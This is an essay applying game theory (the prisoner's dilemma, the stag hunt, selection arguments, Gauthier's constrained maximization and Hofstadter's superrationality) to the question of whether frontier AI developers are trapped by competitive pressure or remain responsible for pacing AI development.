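# Whether Human Choice Can Escape Strategic Incentives, and What This Means for Governing Advanced AI

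## Games, incentives and the claim that actors are trapped

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Appeals to the companies' conscience can work only if that pressure leaves them some choice, in which case they are responsible for how they use it.

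Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position "the classic prisoner's dilemma". AI may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but any company that slows down alone risks defeat. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the companies see it in much the same way. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide.

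The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. Together these make up the players' incentive structure. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player. Ryan and Coffey (2008), in *Games of Strategy*, add that it reflects how desirable the outcome is to that player "for whatever reason", so it may stand for profit alone or for everything the player cares about, including guilt. People often switch between these two meanings when arguing about incentives, so each example below is labeled with the one it uses.

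A strategy is dominant if it gives its player a better outcome than any alternative, whatever the other players do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Two players may be in one even though both would gain if they changed their choices together.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, with what is now the best-known game in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma. Albert Tucker later added a story to the game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor offers the same terms to two robbers held in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early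 parole. If both keep silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges.

Keeping silent counts as cooperating with the other robber, and confessing counts as defecting. Game theorists label the four possible payoffs T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating with a defector. Here T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, and the numbers measure only each robber's own freedom. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

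| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps silent, A gets 3 for silence and 5 for confessing. If B confesses, A gets 0 for silence and 1 for confessing. Confessing gives A more either way, so it is A's dominant strategy. B's position is identical, so both confess and get 1 each, when mutual silence would have given them 3 each. Mutual confession is an equilibrium because a robber who switches to silence alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual silence is not an equilibrium, because a robber who switches to confessing alone rises from 3 to 5. Any payoffs in the same order, T > R > P > S, give the same result. Letting the robbers talk beforehand would not help, because a robber who has promised silence still does better by breaking the promise.

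### The stag hunt

Reversing the order of T and R produces a different kind of problem, the stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) takes this game from Rousseau's remark about hunters who can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, while any of them can catch a hare alone. The payoffs, measured in meat, could be R=4, T=3, P=2 and S=0.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
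| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

No strategy is dominant here. If B hunts stag, A does best to hunt stag (4 against 3); if B hunts hare, A does best to hunt hare (2 against 0). Both matching pairs are Nash equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one with the deer. What A should do depends on how likely B is to turn up. Call that probability p. Hunting stag brings A an average of 4p, and hunting hare brings 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to 2 + p. Stag is the better choice when

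4p > 2 + p, that is, when p > 2/3.

A hunter who thinks B is as likely to desert as to stay expects a payoff of 2 from the stag and 2.5 from the hare, so goes after the hare. Two people who want the same outcome, and know it, can therefore both miss it because they don't trust each other enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives defection an advantage of 1 + p, which is positive for every value of p, so no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice.

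How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on what a hunter gets if the other doesn't cooperate. If hunting the stag alone pays 1 instead of 0, the required probability that the other will also hunt the stag falls from two-thirds to one-half. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that talking before the game may let players reassure each other. With these payoffs, though, a hunter who plans to chase the hare also does better if the other hunts the stag (3 instead of 2). That hunter has reason to make the same promise as an honest one, so talk is less certain to help.

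### More than two players

Economists study the many-player version of the prisoner's dilemma through the public goods game. Ten players each receive $10 and choose whether to keep it or pay it into a common pot. The organiser triples the pot and divides it equally among all ten, so everyone leaves with $30 if all pay in and $10 if nobody does. But a player who pays in $10 gets back only $3 of the $30 it becomes, so paying in costs that player $7 whatever the others do. If nine players pay in and one doesn't, the holdout leaves with $37 and the others with $27. With a hundred players, everyone still leaves with $30 if all pay in, but paying in costs each player $9.70.

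In a collective-action problem, a group would gain from joint effort or restraint, but each member gains by leaving it to the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives a military example. A soldier has little reason to stay and fight if he expects the battle to be won without him, and even less if he expects defeat. If each soldier expects the others to reason this way, the army flees before the enemy has fired.

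When people share a resource, the temptation to defect grows as more of them cooperate, whereas in the public goods game it stays the same. In the "tragedy of the commons", which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968, each herdsman keeps all the income from an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage to the pasture. Those who keep grazing also benefit from their neighbours' restraint, because it leaves them better grass.

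Stag hunts get harder as groups grow for another reason. David Hume, whom Skyrms quotes, thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand could not. With the payoffs above, if a single desertion ruins the hunt, each of two hunters has to be two-thirds sure that the other will stay. In a group of ten who decide independently, each of the other nine has to be about 96 percent reliable before joining is worthwhile. In a group of a thousand, the figure is 99.96 percent.

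Many joint efforts, however, can succeed even if some people don't contribute. If a motion needs 13 votes out of 25 and voting is a nuisance, a supporter who knows that exactly 12 others will vote for it gains by casting the thirteenth vote. Such a game has one equilibrium in which nobody votes and others in which just enough people do. But in a large group, hardly anyone can know whether their own contribution will decide the outcome.

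### Three claims that run together

A sentence such as "no company can stop alone" may be a prediction that actors in this position will defect, a claim that they rationally ought to defect given their aims, or an excuse for them, meaning that nobody can blame them if they do.

Game theorists use the theory both to predict choices and to advise on them, and the difference between these uses soon became clear. In 1950, Flood and Dresher recruited colleagues to play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row, and the players did not always defect. Nash read a draft of the report and replied that this did not show that defecting was irrational in a game played once.

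Suppose two fishing crews share a lake and face a prisoner's dilemma in cash. Each crew earns more by taking a full catch, whatever the other does, but two full catches ruin the lake. In a hungry year, both crews need all the money they can get to feed their children. A full catch would serve that aim, and nobody would blame them for it. Yet both take half, because that is how their parents fished and they have never worked out the payoffs. The prediction that they will defect is false, but the claim that defecting is rational is true, and the excuse for it is sound. In a good year, the same crews work out the payoffs and take full catches to pay for bigger boats, and the village that depends on the lake goes short. The prediction and the rationality claim are now true, but the excuse fails. Later, a buyer offers so much for fish from a healthy lake that half a catch earns more whatever the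 other crew does, but both crews are used to taking full catches and continue to do so. The prediction is true again, but the rationality claim is false because defecting no longer serves the crews' own aims.

Statements about AI shift between these claims within a few words. *Pacing the Frontier* refers to pressure. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which is a prediction. Axios reported that its signatories acknowledged that no laboratory can *afford* to stop, which is a judgement about losses and aims. To excuse a company for continuing, any of these claims needs a further premise about how large a loss the company may fairly refuse to accept, given the harm it might do to others by continuing.

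Freese (2026), in *Competition Is Not an Excuse*, grants that each company can make a rational case for continuing, and sees little use in asking companies to develop stronger moral character when billions are at stake. But Freese objects to using competition as an argument against regulation. If rivals punish whichever company behaves responsibly, that is the usual reason for having rules that apply to all of them. This seems right, though it leaves open how much blame a company deserves before such rules exist.

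In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes how the excuse can take hold. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and left in 2026. Employees who believe that their company will do more good than its competitors have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety then become easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind. This is one person's impression of one firm, but people set that bar and could lower it, so "having no choice" describes their situation poorly.

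### The trap thesis

The trap thesis is the claim that actors facing a bad equilibrium will end up in it whatever they value or intend. This is the most sweeping form of the prediction. Hardin came close to it when he wrote that each herdsman is "locked into a system that compels him to increase his herd without limit".

People in the AI industry more often make a weaker claim. Martin finds a "collective fatalism" there, a belief that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. In a passage that appears in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote "This is the trap", arguing that AI offers so much power and money that humanity will find it "very difficult" to restrain the technology in any way. This stops short of calling restraint impossible. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic would let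 outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but that limiting the rate of progress needed coordination across the industry and eventually among governments. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it.

The thesis deserves to be taken seriously beyond prisoner's dilemmas too. Skyrms asks how a population of hare hunters could ever become stag hunters if people gradually copy whichever strategy earns more. With the payoffs used above and random pairing, stag hunters earn more only when they already make up over two-thirds of the population. Below that share their numbers shrink, so a small group of them disappears. Even with a small amount of random switching between strategies, the population spends nearly all its time hunting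 hare in the long run, although everyone would prefer the equilibrium in which all hunt stag.

The result depends, however, on who meets whom. In a model that Skyrms built with Robin Pemantle, the payoffs from each meeting are the same as before, but players also learn which partners to seek out. Stag hunters find one another and prosper, and if players sort themselves faster than they change strategy, the hare hunters slowly start to imitate the stag hunters.

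An equilibrium is specific to a particular game, and it means only that no player can gain by changing their own choice while everything else stays fixed. The claim that actors are trapped also requires that nothing else can change. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on group action, lists several things that can: the players may meet repeatedly, have reputations to lose, sign enforceable contracts, or know a good deal about how the others think.

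Actors might escape strategic incentives in several ways. They may care about more than money or advantage, though whether this changes the game or only describes it correctly depends on what payoffs measure, which is disputed. They may also reason differently about the same payoffs, for example by treating a similar player's decision as tied to their own. Experiments show how often people cooperate and under what conditions. Players who deal with each other repeatedly can reward and punish one another, and a credible commitment, a promise that a player cannot break or would lose by breaking, can change what the others expect. Communities can write and enforce their own rules. States and scientists can agree to leave a dangerous technology alone, through treaties or professional restraint, and how well such agreements hold depends partly on verification, the means of checking what the other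 parties do.

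## Do incentives decide, or do people?

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) argues for something close to the trap thesis with a story about a lake where a thousand companies each run an identical fish farm. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each one costs every farm $1 a month, which wipes out the profit. A filter that costs $300 a month stops a farm's waste, so when every farm uses one, each earns $700. Then a farmer named Steve switches his filter off. He earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they begin to copy him. Once 400 filters are off, Steve earns $600, less than he made when everyone filtered, and those who still filter earn $300.

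Switching off a filter saves a farmer $300 and costs that farmer $1, whatever the others do, but it costs the other 999 farms $999 in total. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players and profits as the payoffs. Steve eventually campaigns for a pact to keep the filters on. Everyone signs except Mike, who now makes $999, and other farmers start switching their filters off again.

The essay takes its title from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which the demon Moloch keeps the world miserable though nobody wants it that way. Alexander personifies the system as Moloch to emphasize that nobody is in charge of it. He finds much the same pattern in fourteen examples, ranging from arms races to cancer. People compete for something, and a chance arises to get more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper and the rest die out, until everyone has made the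 sacrifice and nobody is ahead. A sweatshop owner and many of his rivals might like to pay better wages, but whoever raises wages must also raise prices, and then goes bankrupt. Alexander writes that Moloch sets business practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter".

Unlike the lake, one of his illustrations has a good equilibrium as well as a bad one, as the stag hunt does. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks this rule or fails to enforce it. Everybody hates the rule, yet it lasts. But if the citizens all expected one another to stop, none of them would gain by carrying on, so a believable announcement might be enough to move them to the good equilibrium. An announcement would not clean the lake, because Steve gains $299 by switching off his filter whatever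 he expects the others to do.

Alexander also explains why the world isn't worse. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain competition, and competitors often win by giving others what they want. A coffee plantation, for example, has to please its customers and keep its workers. He fears that technology will weaken these restraints.

### How motives could drop out

The farmers on the lake care only about money, so their example doesn't show that a trap can hold people whatever they value. Showing that requires a further argument, which the example of the sweatshop owner who goes bankrupt provides.

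Blume and Easley (2007) note in *Market Competition and Selection* that most economic models assume firms maximize profits with full knowledge of their technology and prices. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that no firm could do this in an uncertain world, and that economists could manage without the assumption. Suppose thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will soon be, although none of the travelers planned anything. If the gas stations move to another road, the traffic will move there too, even if no driver changes route.

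Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their reasoning or motives. Even if every employer truthfully tells a researcher that he didn't adjust his workforce when wages rose, firms that happen to use less labor will have lower costs and a better chance of surviving. The average firm will therefore end up with fewer workers relative to its capital.

The argument supports the trap thesis if we apply it to scruples instead of labor. Some farmers pollute out of greed and some because they have never thought about it, while others run filters because they love the lake. If the filter costs more than a farm's profit margin, only polluters will still be in business after some years, even though no farmer's motives have changed.

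However, this prediction is about the population of firms, and Alchian explicitly said that it doesn't imply that any particular firm will change its ways. A farmer who loves the lake can keep filtering until the money runs out, and the argument doesn't predict whether the farmer will.

Alchian's condition for survival is also weaker than the trap thesis needs. A firm must make a profit, but not the largest possible profit, and it does so by beating its actual competitors. In a race, someone wins "even if all the competitors loaf". But Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that if competition is intense and lasts long enough, only the firms that maximize profits will survive.

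Luck also affects which companies survive. Alchian cites a calculation by the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A company may likewise survive for a century by luck, so its habits need not be the ones that competition rewards.

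### One exit or several

In 1972 Spiro Latsis, a philosopher of economics, gave the name "situational determinism" to explanations that derive what people do from their situation alone. For example, if only one gate of a stadium is open, you can predict how a spectator will leave knowing only that he wants to go home. If several gates are open, you may need to know where he parked or whether he hates crowds. For Latsis, a seller in a perfectly competitive market has only one exit, because any choice except the most profitable one means ruin. A company with a few large rivals has several, so you have to look inside the company to predict what it will do. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, agrees with critics that Latsis's case for an alternative kind of theory conflicted with the philosophy of science he relied on. That conflict does not affect his distinction between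 situations with one exit and those with several.

Karl Popper recommended explaining behavior by the "logic of the situation" because this makes psychology almost unnecessary. Langlois (1998), in *Rule-following, expertise, and rationality*, replies that the psychology may be trivial in some situations and far from trivial in others. He takes an example from the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. After the United States imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, some drivers slowed down, some switched to other transport, and others bought CB radios and radar detectors and kept speeding. They were all responding to the same law, but the law didn't determine which response each chose. The speeders also changed their own situation, since a driver with a good radar detector has less to fear from the police.

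Debra Satz and John Ferejohn used a similar contrast in 1994 to identify where rational choice theories explain the most. According to Protevi's *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (2016), they hold that such a theory need not describe anyone's psychology. Where a social position comes with strong constraints, we can attribute interests to whoever occupies it and use those interests to explain their behavior. This suits a firm in a competitive market, which won't survive long if it neglects profit. It suits individuals less well, because they don't face the same threat to their survival when they overpay for something like soap.

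The selection argument therefore holds only if there are many rivals, thin margins and enough time. A firm with a profit margin of 2 percent that spends 3 percent of its revenue acting on a scruple makes a loss. With a margin of 30 percent, it could spend the same and still keep 27 percent. Now suppose a scrupulous firm grows by 5 percent a year and a ruthless rival of the same size grows by 10 percent. The scrupulous firm will take about fifteen years to fall to half its rival's size. If the harm will happen within three years or not at all, selection will have had little effect by then.

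When a few firms dominate a market, their profit margins may allow choices that a fish farmer couldn't afford. Outside funding has a less predictable effect. A company funded by investors can lose money for years, so its survival depends on what they want. They may be patient or insist on faster growth than its customers would. Even an investor who admires a company's scruples has to consider whether later investors will too. Founders who hold a majority of the votes have more freedom because shareholders can't dismiss them for accepting lower profits, though staff can still leave and lenders can refuse to lend.

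Two firms with high profit margins may still face a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns more by defecting. But if they can survive without defecting, the motives of the people in charge affect what the firms do. A founder who can give up profit to be careful can also give it up to be reckless. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a thousand fish farms are a poor model for them unless someone can show that they too are within a few percent of going out of business.

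In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, a reply to Alexander, Zvi suspects that people who despair assume competition is perfect, at least in the long run. Perfect competition would destroy everything that doesn't help a competitor win. Because many such things still exist, *Perfect Competition*, the next essay in the series, concludes that competition is imperfect. That is true of the world as a whole so far, but it can't show how much room a given industry leaves for such things, and it doesn't answer Alexander's worry about technology.

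### What the payoffs already contain

Suppose the fish farmers do have some room to act on their other concerns. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that they would need to care about one another very little, and proposes replacing Alexander's wholly selfish actors with ones who are 95 percent selfish. If that means Steve values someone else's dollar at five cents, he would still switch off his filter. He gains $299 by doing so, and he counts the $999 that it costs his neighbors as a loss of about $50. He would have to value their dollars at 30 cents before he left the filter on.

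A Steve who cares that much is still in a prisoner's dilemma if the payoffs are profits. If they measure everything he cares about, he isn't, because keeping the filter on is the better choice for him. The game theorist Ken Binmore argues that payoffs describe what a player would choose. That T is greater than R means that the player would defect if he knew the other was cooperating, and that P is greater than S means that he would defect if he knew the other was defecting. A consistent player who would defect in both cases will also defect when he doesn't know which case he is in. On this definition, it is a tautology that rational players defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and anyone who cooperates was playing a different game.

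The game between the two robbers in the original story is easy to change. Suppose guilt would lower each robber's payoff by 3 points, either for betraying a partner who kept silent or for confessing at all.

| What the payoffs include | T | R | P | S | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom only | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Freedom, and guilt for betraying a silent partner | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |
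| Freedom, and guilt for any confession | 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 | Silence is dominant |

Binmore's argument does not support the trap thesis, which is supposed to hold whatever people value. If the payoffs already include what people value, then people with other values are playing a different game, which may have a better outcome. If the payoffs are profits or years of freedom, the tautology no longer applies, because the definition of the game does not require people to maximize those. The thesis looks certain only if profits or years of freedom are treated as payoffs in Binmore's sense.

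The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected to treating choice and preference as the same thing. In "Rational Fools" (1977), he distinguishes two ways of caring about other people. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, you feel sympathy, and helping the victim also helps you. If the knowledge doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, you have a commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a payoff that measures a person's welfare, but commitment doesn't, because a committed person may knowingly choose what is worse for herself.

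Sen tells of a boy who lets his friend choose between a large apple and a small one, and protests when the friend takes the large one. The friend asks which he would have taken, and the boy says the small one. The friend replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. The friend's reply is sound if people always choose what is best for themselves, but the boy might have taken the small apple out of a commitment to good manners while wanting the large one.

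Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, accepts Sen's distinction but rejects the idea that committed people act against their preferences. He defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, which ranks options by everything the person thinks relevant, including moral commitments. A robber who keeps silent out of loyalty therefore prefers, all things considered, to keep silent. Hausman also disagrees with Binmore. He thinks preferences are states of mind that help explain choices, so behavior can't define them. For instance, each robber prefers the outcomes in which the other keeps silent, but his choices can't reveal this preference because he doesn't control what the other does.

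Much of this dispute is about how widely to use the word "preference". Hausman's usage seems better suited to game theory, because the theory can then cover loyal robbers as well as selfish ones. But it also means that nobody can tell which game two people are playing without knowing their commitments, which a company's accounts won't show.

"Escaping" a dilemma in profits can therefore mean changing the payoffs, for example with a fine that makes defection unprofitable, or acting against the existing payoffs, as a manager does when she turns down a profitable deal because she gave her word. If the payoffs include her commitments, however, she isn't acting against them. Cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma then needs a different defense, such as those offered by David Gauthier and team reasoning theorists.

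People also act against their payoffs out of habit. Langlois describes what the economist Viktor Vanberg calls genuine rule-following, in which people keep to a rule without weighing each case. An American pulling out of a parking lot in Melbourne may drive on the right, even though he wants to keep left. Langlois thinks that an established norm is largely self-enforcing in routine situations, where people gain little by breaking it, and that sanctions are for the unusual cases in which someone has more to gain. If so, habit alone probably won't restrain companies with billions at stake.

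### "The incentives" as an excuse

Yarkoni (2018), in *No, it's not The Incentives—it's you*, objects to scientists blaming incentives for practices they agree are bad, then dropping the subject. One such practice is trying one analysis after another until a publishable result appears. The psychologist Diederik Stapel, who confessed to fabricating the data behind more than 50 publications, also blamed the pressure to publish, but Yarkoni has never heard a colleague accept this as a justification. Other researchers faced the same pressure and didn't invent data, so they evidently could resist it, and Yarkoni thinks they shouldn't use it to excuse their own smaller offenses.

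This last step is too quick. Hunger may excuse stealing bread without excusing a bank robbery, and the threat of losing a career might excuse a small lapse but not a large one. Yarkoni's stronger objection is that people who blame the incentives rarely offer evidence that behaving well would have harmed their careers much. Most graduate students won't get a permanent research post whatever they do. In Yarkoni's illustration, cutting corners might raise a student's chances from 7 percent to 11. The pressure also continues after researchers succeed. Yarkoni can think of at least six who promised to do better once they were in a stronger position, and none who meaningfully did.

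Some readers replied with evidence of their own. One junior researcher had looked through funders' guidelines for assessing applications and found that sharing data and publishing openly counted for nothing, while publications, weighted by journal prestige, made up 50 to 85 percent of the assessment. The researcher shared data anyway, expecting no reward.

Another reader made the Darwinian argument that bad incentives can favor people who were more willing to compromise from the start, without corrupting honest scientists. This is Alchian's argument again, and it fits universities better than it fits large companies, because many applicants compete for a few posts, decade after decade. Yarkoni's own illustrative figures show how strong the effect could be. Suppose half of all applicants cut corners, and 11 percent of the corner-cutters get posts, compared with 7 percent of the others. Then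 61 percent of the new professors are corner-cutters. If each generation of students divides in the same proportions as its professors, the figure rises to 71 percent in the second generation and passes 90 percent in the fifth. An advantage of four percentage points could therefore transform the profession, even though it is a poor excuse for any one student to cut corners.

A third reader accepted that incentives don't excuse anyone, but thought it pointless to expect large numbers of people to behave better just because they should. This prediction seems right, and Yarkoni can agree with it. In replies to readers, Yarkoni asked only that people take some of the responsibility for what they do, like a driver who had a good reason to speed but still pays the fine.

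The reply that virtue doesn't scale is weaker when it comes from people who set the incentives for others. One of Yarkoni's readers pointed out that scientists themselves, especially senior ones, review papers and grant applications. A student who refuses to cut corners changes little beyond her own prospects, but a professor who persuades a hiring committee to read applicants' papers instead of counting them changes what every applicant could gain by cutting corners. Employees of AI companies who argue over whether to quit disagree partly about whether their own position is more like the student's or the professor's.

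## Arguments for cooperating in a single dilemma

Two robbers who reason correctly about their own interests both confess, and they end up worse off than two who reason badly and both keep silent. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this doesn't show the correct reasoning is flawed. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if people achieve the aims it gives them less well when they all successfully follow it than when none of them do. The theory that each person should do what is best for himself fits this description in a prisoner's dilemma. But it is a theory about individuals, not a rule for groups, and each robber who follows it does better than he would have done by keeping silent, whatever the other did.

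Parfit thought this kind of failure more damaging to ordinary morality, because the point of moral rules is that everyone should follow them. Most people think parents should put their own children first. Suppose two parents who can't communicate must each choose between rescuing one of her own children and rescuing two of the other's. Whatever the other does, each saves one more of her own children by putting them first. But if both do so, each family gets back one child instead of the two it would have if both had rescued the other's children. Neither parent is selfish. Mintoff (1993) points out in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that a prisoner's dilemma requires only that people value different things, such as the safety of different children.

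An argument that a rational robber can keep silent therefore has to show more than that both robbers do badly if both confess. It has to work even if they will never meet again and nobody enforces promises. The payoffs must already include guilt and loyalty, since these could otherwise explain a robber's silence without any new reasoning. No such argument is possible on Binmore's definition of a payoff. The economist Robert Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, instead defines payoffs by what a person would choose if no other rational agent were involved, which leaves open what she should do when one is.

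### Being the kind of person who cooperates

Thomas Hobbes thought that people need a sovereign to make them keep their agreements, since each would otherwise gain by breaking them. David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tried to do without the sovereign by asking which kind of person it is best to be, rather than which act is best. He compared a straightforward maximizer, who always does what is best for himself, with a constrained maximizer, who is willing to cooperate with others who are willing too.

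Gauthier gave the four outcomes the payoffs T=1, R=2/3, P=1/3 and S=0. As Mintoff explains, a constrained maximizer estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate, and cooperates if she expects to get more by doing so than she would if nobody cooperated. With these payoffs, she cooperates when the other player's chance of cooperating is above one-half, even though she would expect to get still more by defecting.

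Whether it pays to be such a person depends on how well people can read each other. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer fools one of them and exploits her. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1/3. The average payoffs are then

straightforward: 1/3 + (2/3)rq

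constrained: 1/3 + (1/3)rp − (1/3)(1 − r)q

and the constrained maximizer does better when

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, p must be more than three times q for them to do better than straightforward maximizers. With p at 80 percent and q at 20 percent, constrained maximizers average 0.43 and straightforward ones 0.40. If only a tenth of the population are constrained maximizers, p must be more than 11 times q, and at the same 80 and 20 percent they average 0.30 against 0.35. A few cooperators among many defectors therefore do badly, like the small group of stag hunters in Skyrms's model. Even where almost everyone is a constrained maximizer, p must be about twice q.

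The calculation treats r as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case therefore applies only to a single actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules. If everyone is choosing what kind of person to be, each has to guess what the others will choose, and the choice looks like a stag hunt. It is also unclear whether constrained maximization is the best disposition. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote computer programs to represent different dispositions. One of them, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cooperates only with players who would defect if it didn't. It does as well as constrained maximization against most of the opponents considered, and better against players who cooperate unconditionally, because it exploits them.

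A deeper objection is that it may be rational to have a disposition but irrational to act on it. Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to hurt a man's family unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally. Similarly, a prisoner might be right to become a constrained maximizer but still make a mistake by keeping silent when the prosecutor questions him.

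*Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009) defends the disposition from the viewpoint of someone deciding in advance. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out unless something unforeseen happens, even if she could gain by dropping it at the last step. In David Hume's example of two farmers, one farmer's corn is ripe today and her neighbor's will be ripe tomorrow. If he helps her today, she will have nothing to gain by helping him tomorrow. He foresees this and stays at home, so both lose their harvests. With Gauthier's payoffs, a farmer who always reconsiders gets 1/3, while one whose neighbor knows she is resolute gets 2/3.

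This is a good reason to be resolute today, but tomorrow her corn will be in the barn and she will gain nothing by spending a day helping. McClennen answers that she foresaw this when she made the plan, so she has learned nothing that could justify abandoning it. Someone who thinks the rationality of each act depends on its own consequences will reply that she has already received the benefit. The reply seems right about the act, but people who live by it will lose many harvests. Being resolute also doesn't help a farmer whose neighbor can't tell that she is.

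### Choosing as similar people will choose

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invited twenty friends to play a prisoner's dilemma by telephone, as he recounts in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). Each friend was to choose once, without consulting anyone, and that choice would apply in a game with each of the other nineteen. The payoffs were the same as in the robbers' dilemma (5, 3, 1 and 0), but in dollars. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter asked them to think only of their own winnings.

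Hofstadter expected most of the players to cooperate, and he compared their choice to an arithmetic problem. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. Likewise, if reason alone determines the right choice in his game, everyone who reasons correctly will make the same choice. Either they all cooperate and get $57 each, or they all defect and get $19 each, and every player prefers $57. Hofstadter calls people superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do so.

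Fourteen of the twenty defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. One defector came close to Hofstadter's argument, but he used his similarity to the others only to predict their choices, not to make his own. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical, and concluded that about a third of the others would cooperate. He then calculated that defecting would pay him about three times as much as cooperating.

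Superrational players sometimes act differently from one another. Hofstadter also imagines a trillionaire who offers a billion dollars to twenty people, to be paid only if exactly one of them replies. If the twenty think alike, their best policy is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular number comes up, which gives about a 38 percent chance of exactly one reply. Anyone whose number doesn't come up has to accept the roll, although they might think that replying anyway could do no harm.

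Real people are not perfect copies of one another, but the argument can do with less. Suppose that, whichever choice a player makes, the other will match it with probability m. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating brings an average of 3m, and defecting brings m + 5(1 − m), which comes to 5 − 4m. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

3m > 5 − 4m, that is, when m > 5/7.

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when m, the probability that the other player makes the same choice, is above about 71 percent. At 90 percent, a cooperator expects $2.70 and a defector $1.40. But m has to be this high whether a player cooperates or defects. If nine people in ten defect regardless of what their partner is like, a defector's partner will match him 90 percent of the time, but a cooperator's partner will do so only 10 percent of the time. The case for cooperating therefore depends on how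 much one player's cooperation raises the probability that the other cooperates.

Evidential decision theorists accept this calculation because they evaluate an act by the outcome they would expect on learning that they had done it. Causal decision theorists object that a choice can be evidence of something without causing it. People who visit doctors are more likely to be ill than people who don't, but avoiding doctors doesn't cure anyone. Similarly, they argue, the other player's answer may already be in a sealed envelope, and my choice can't change it, so I gain by defecting whatever the answer is.

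The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the dispute to Newcomb's problem, in which a player may take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if he expected her to take it alone, and nothing if he expected her to take both. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both yields $1,000 more, just as defecting always yields more than cooperating. Yet people who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million. By the evidential calculation, taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Hofstadter's game requires a much closer match between the players' choices because the gain from defecting is larger relative to the gain from the other player's cooperation.

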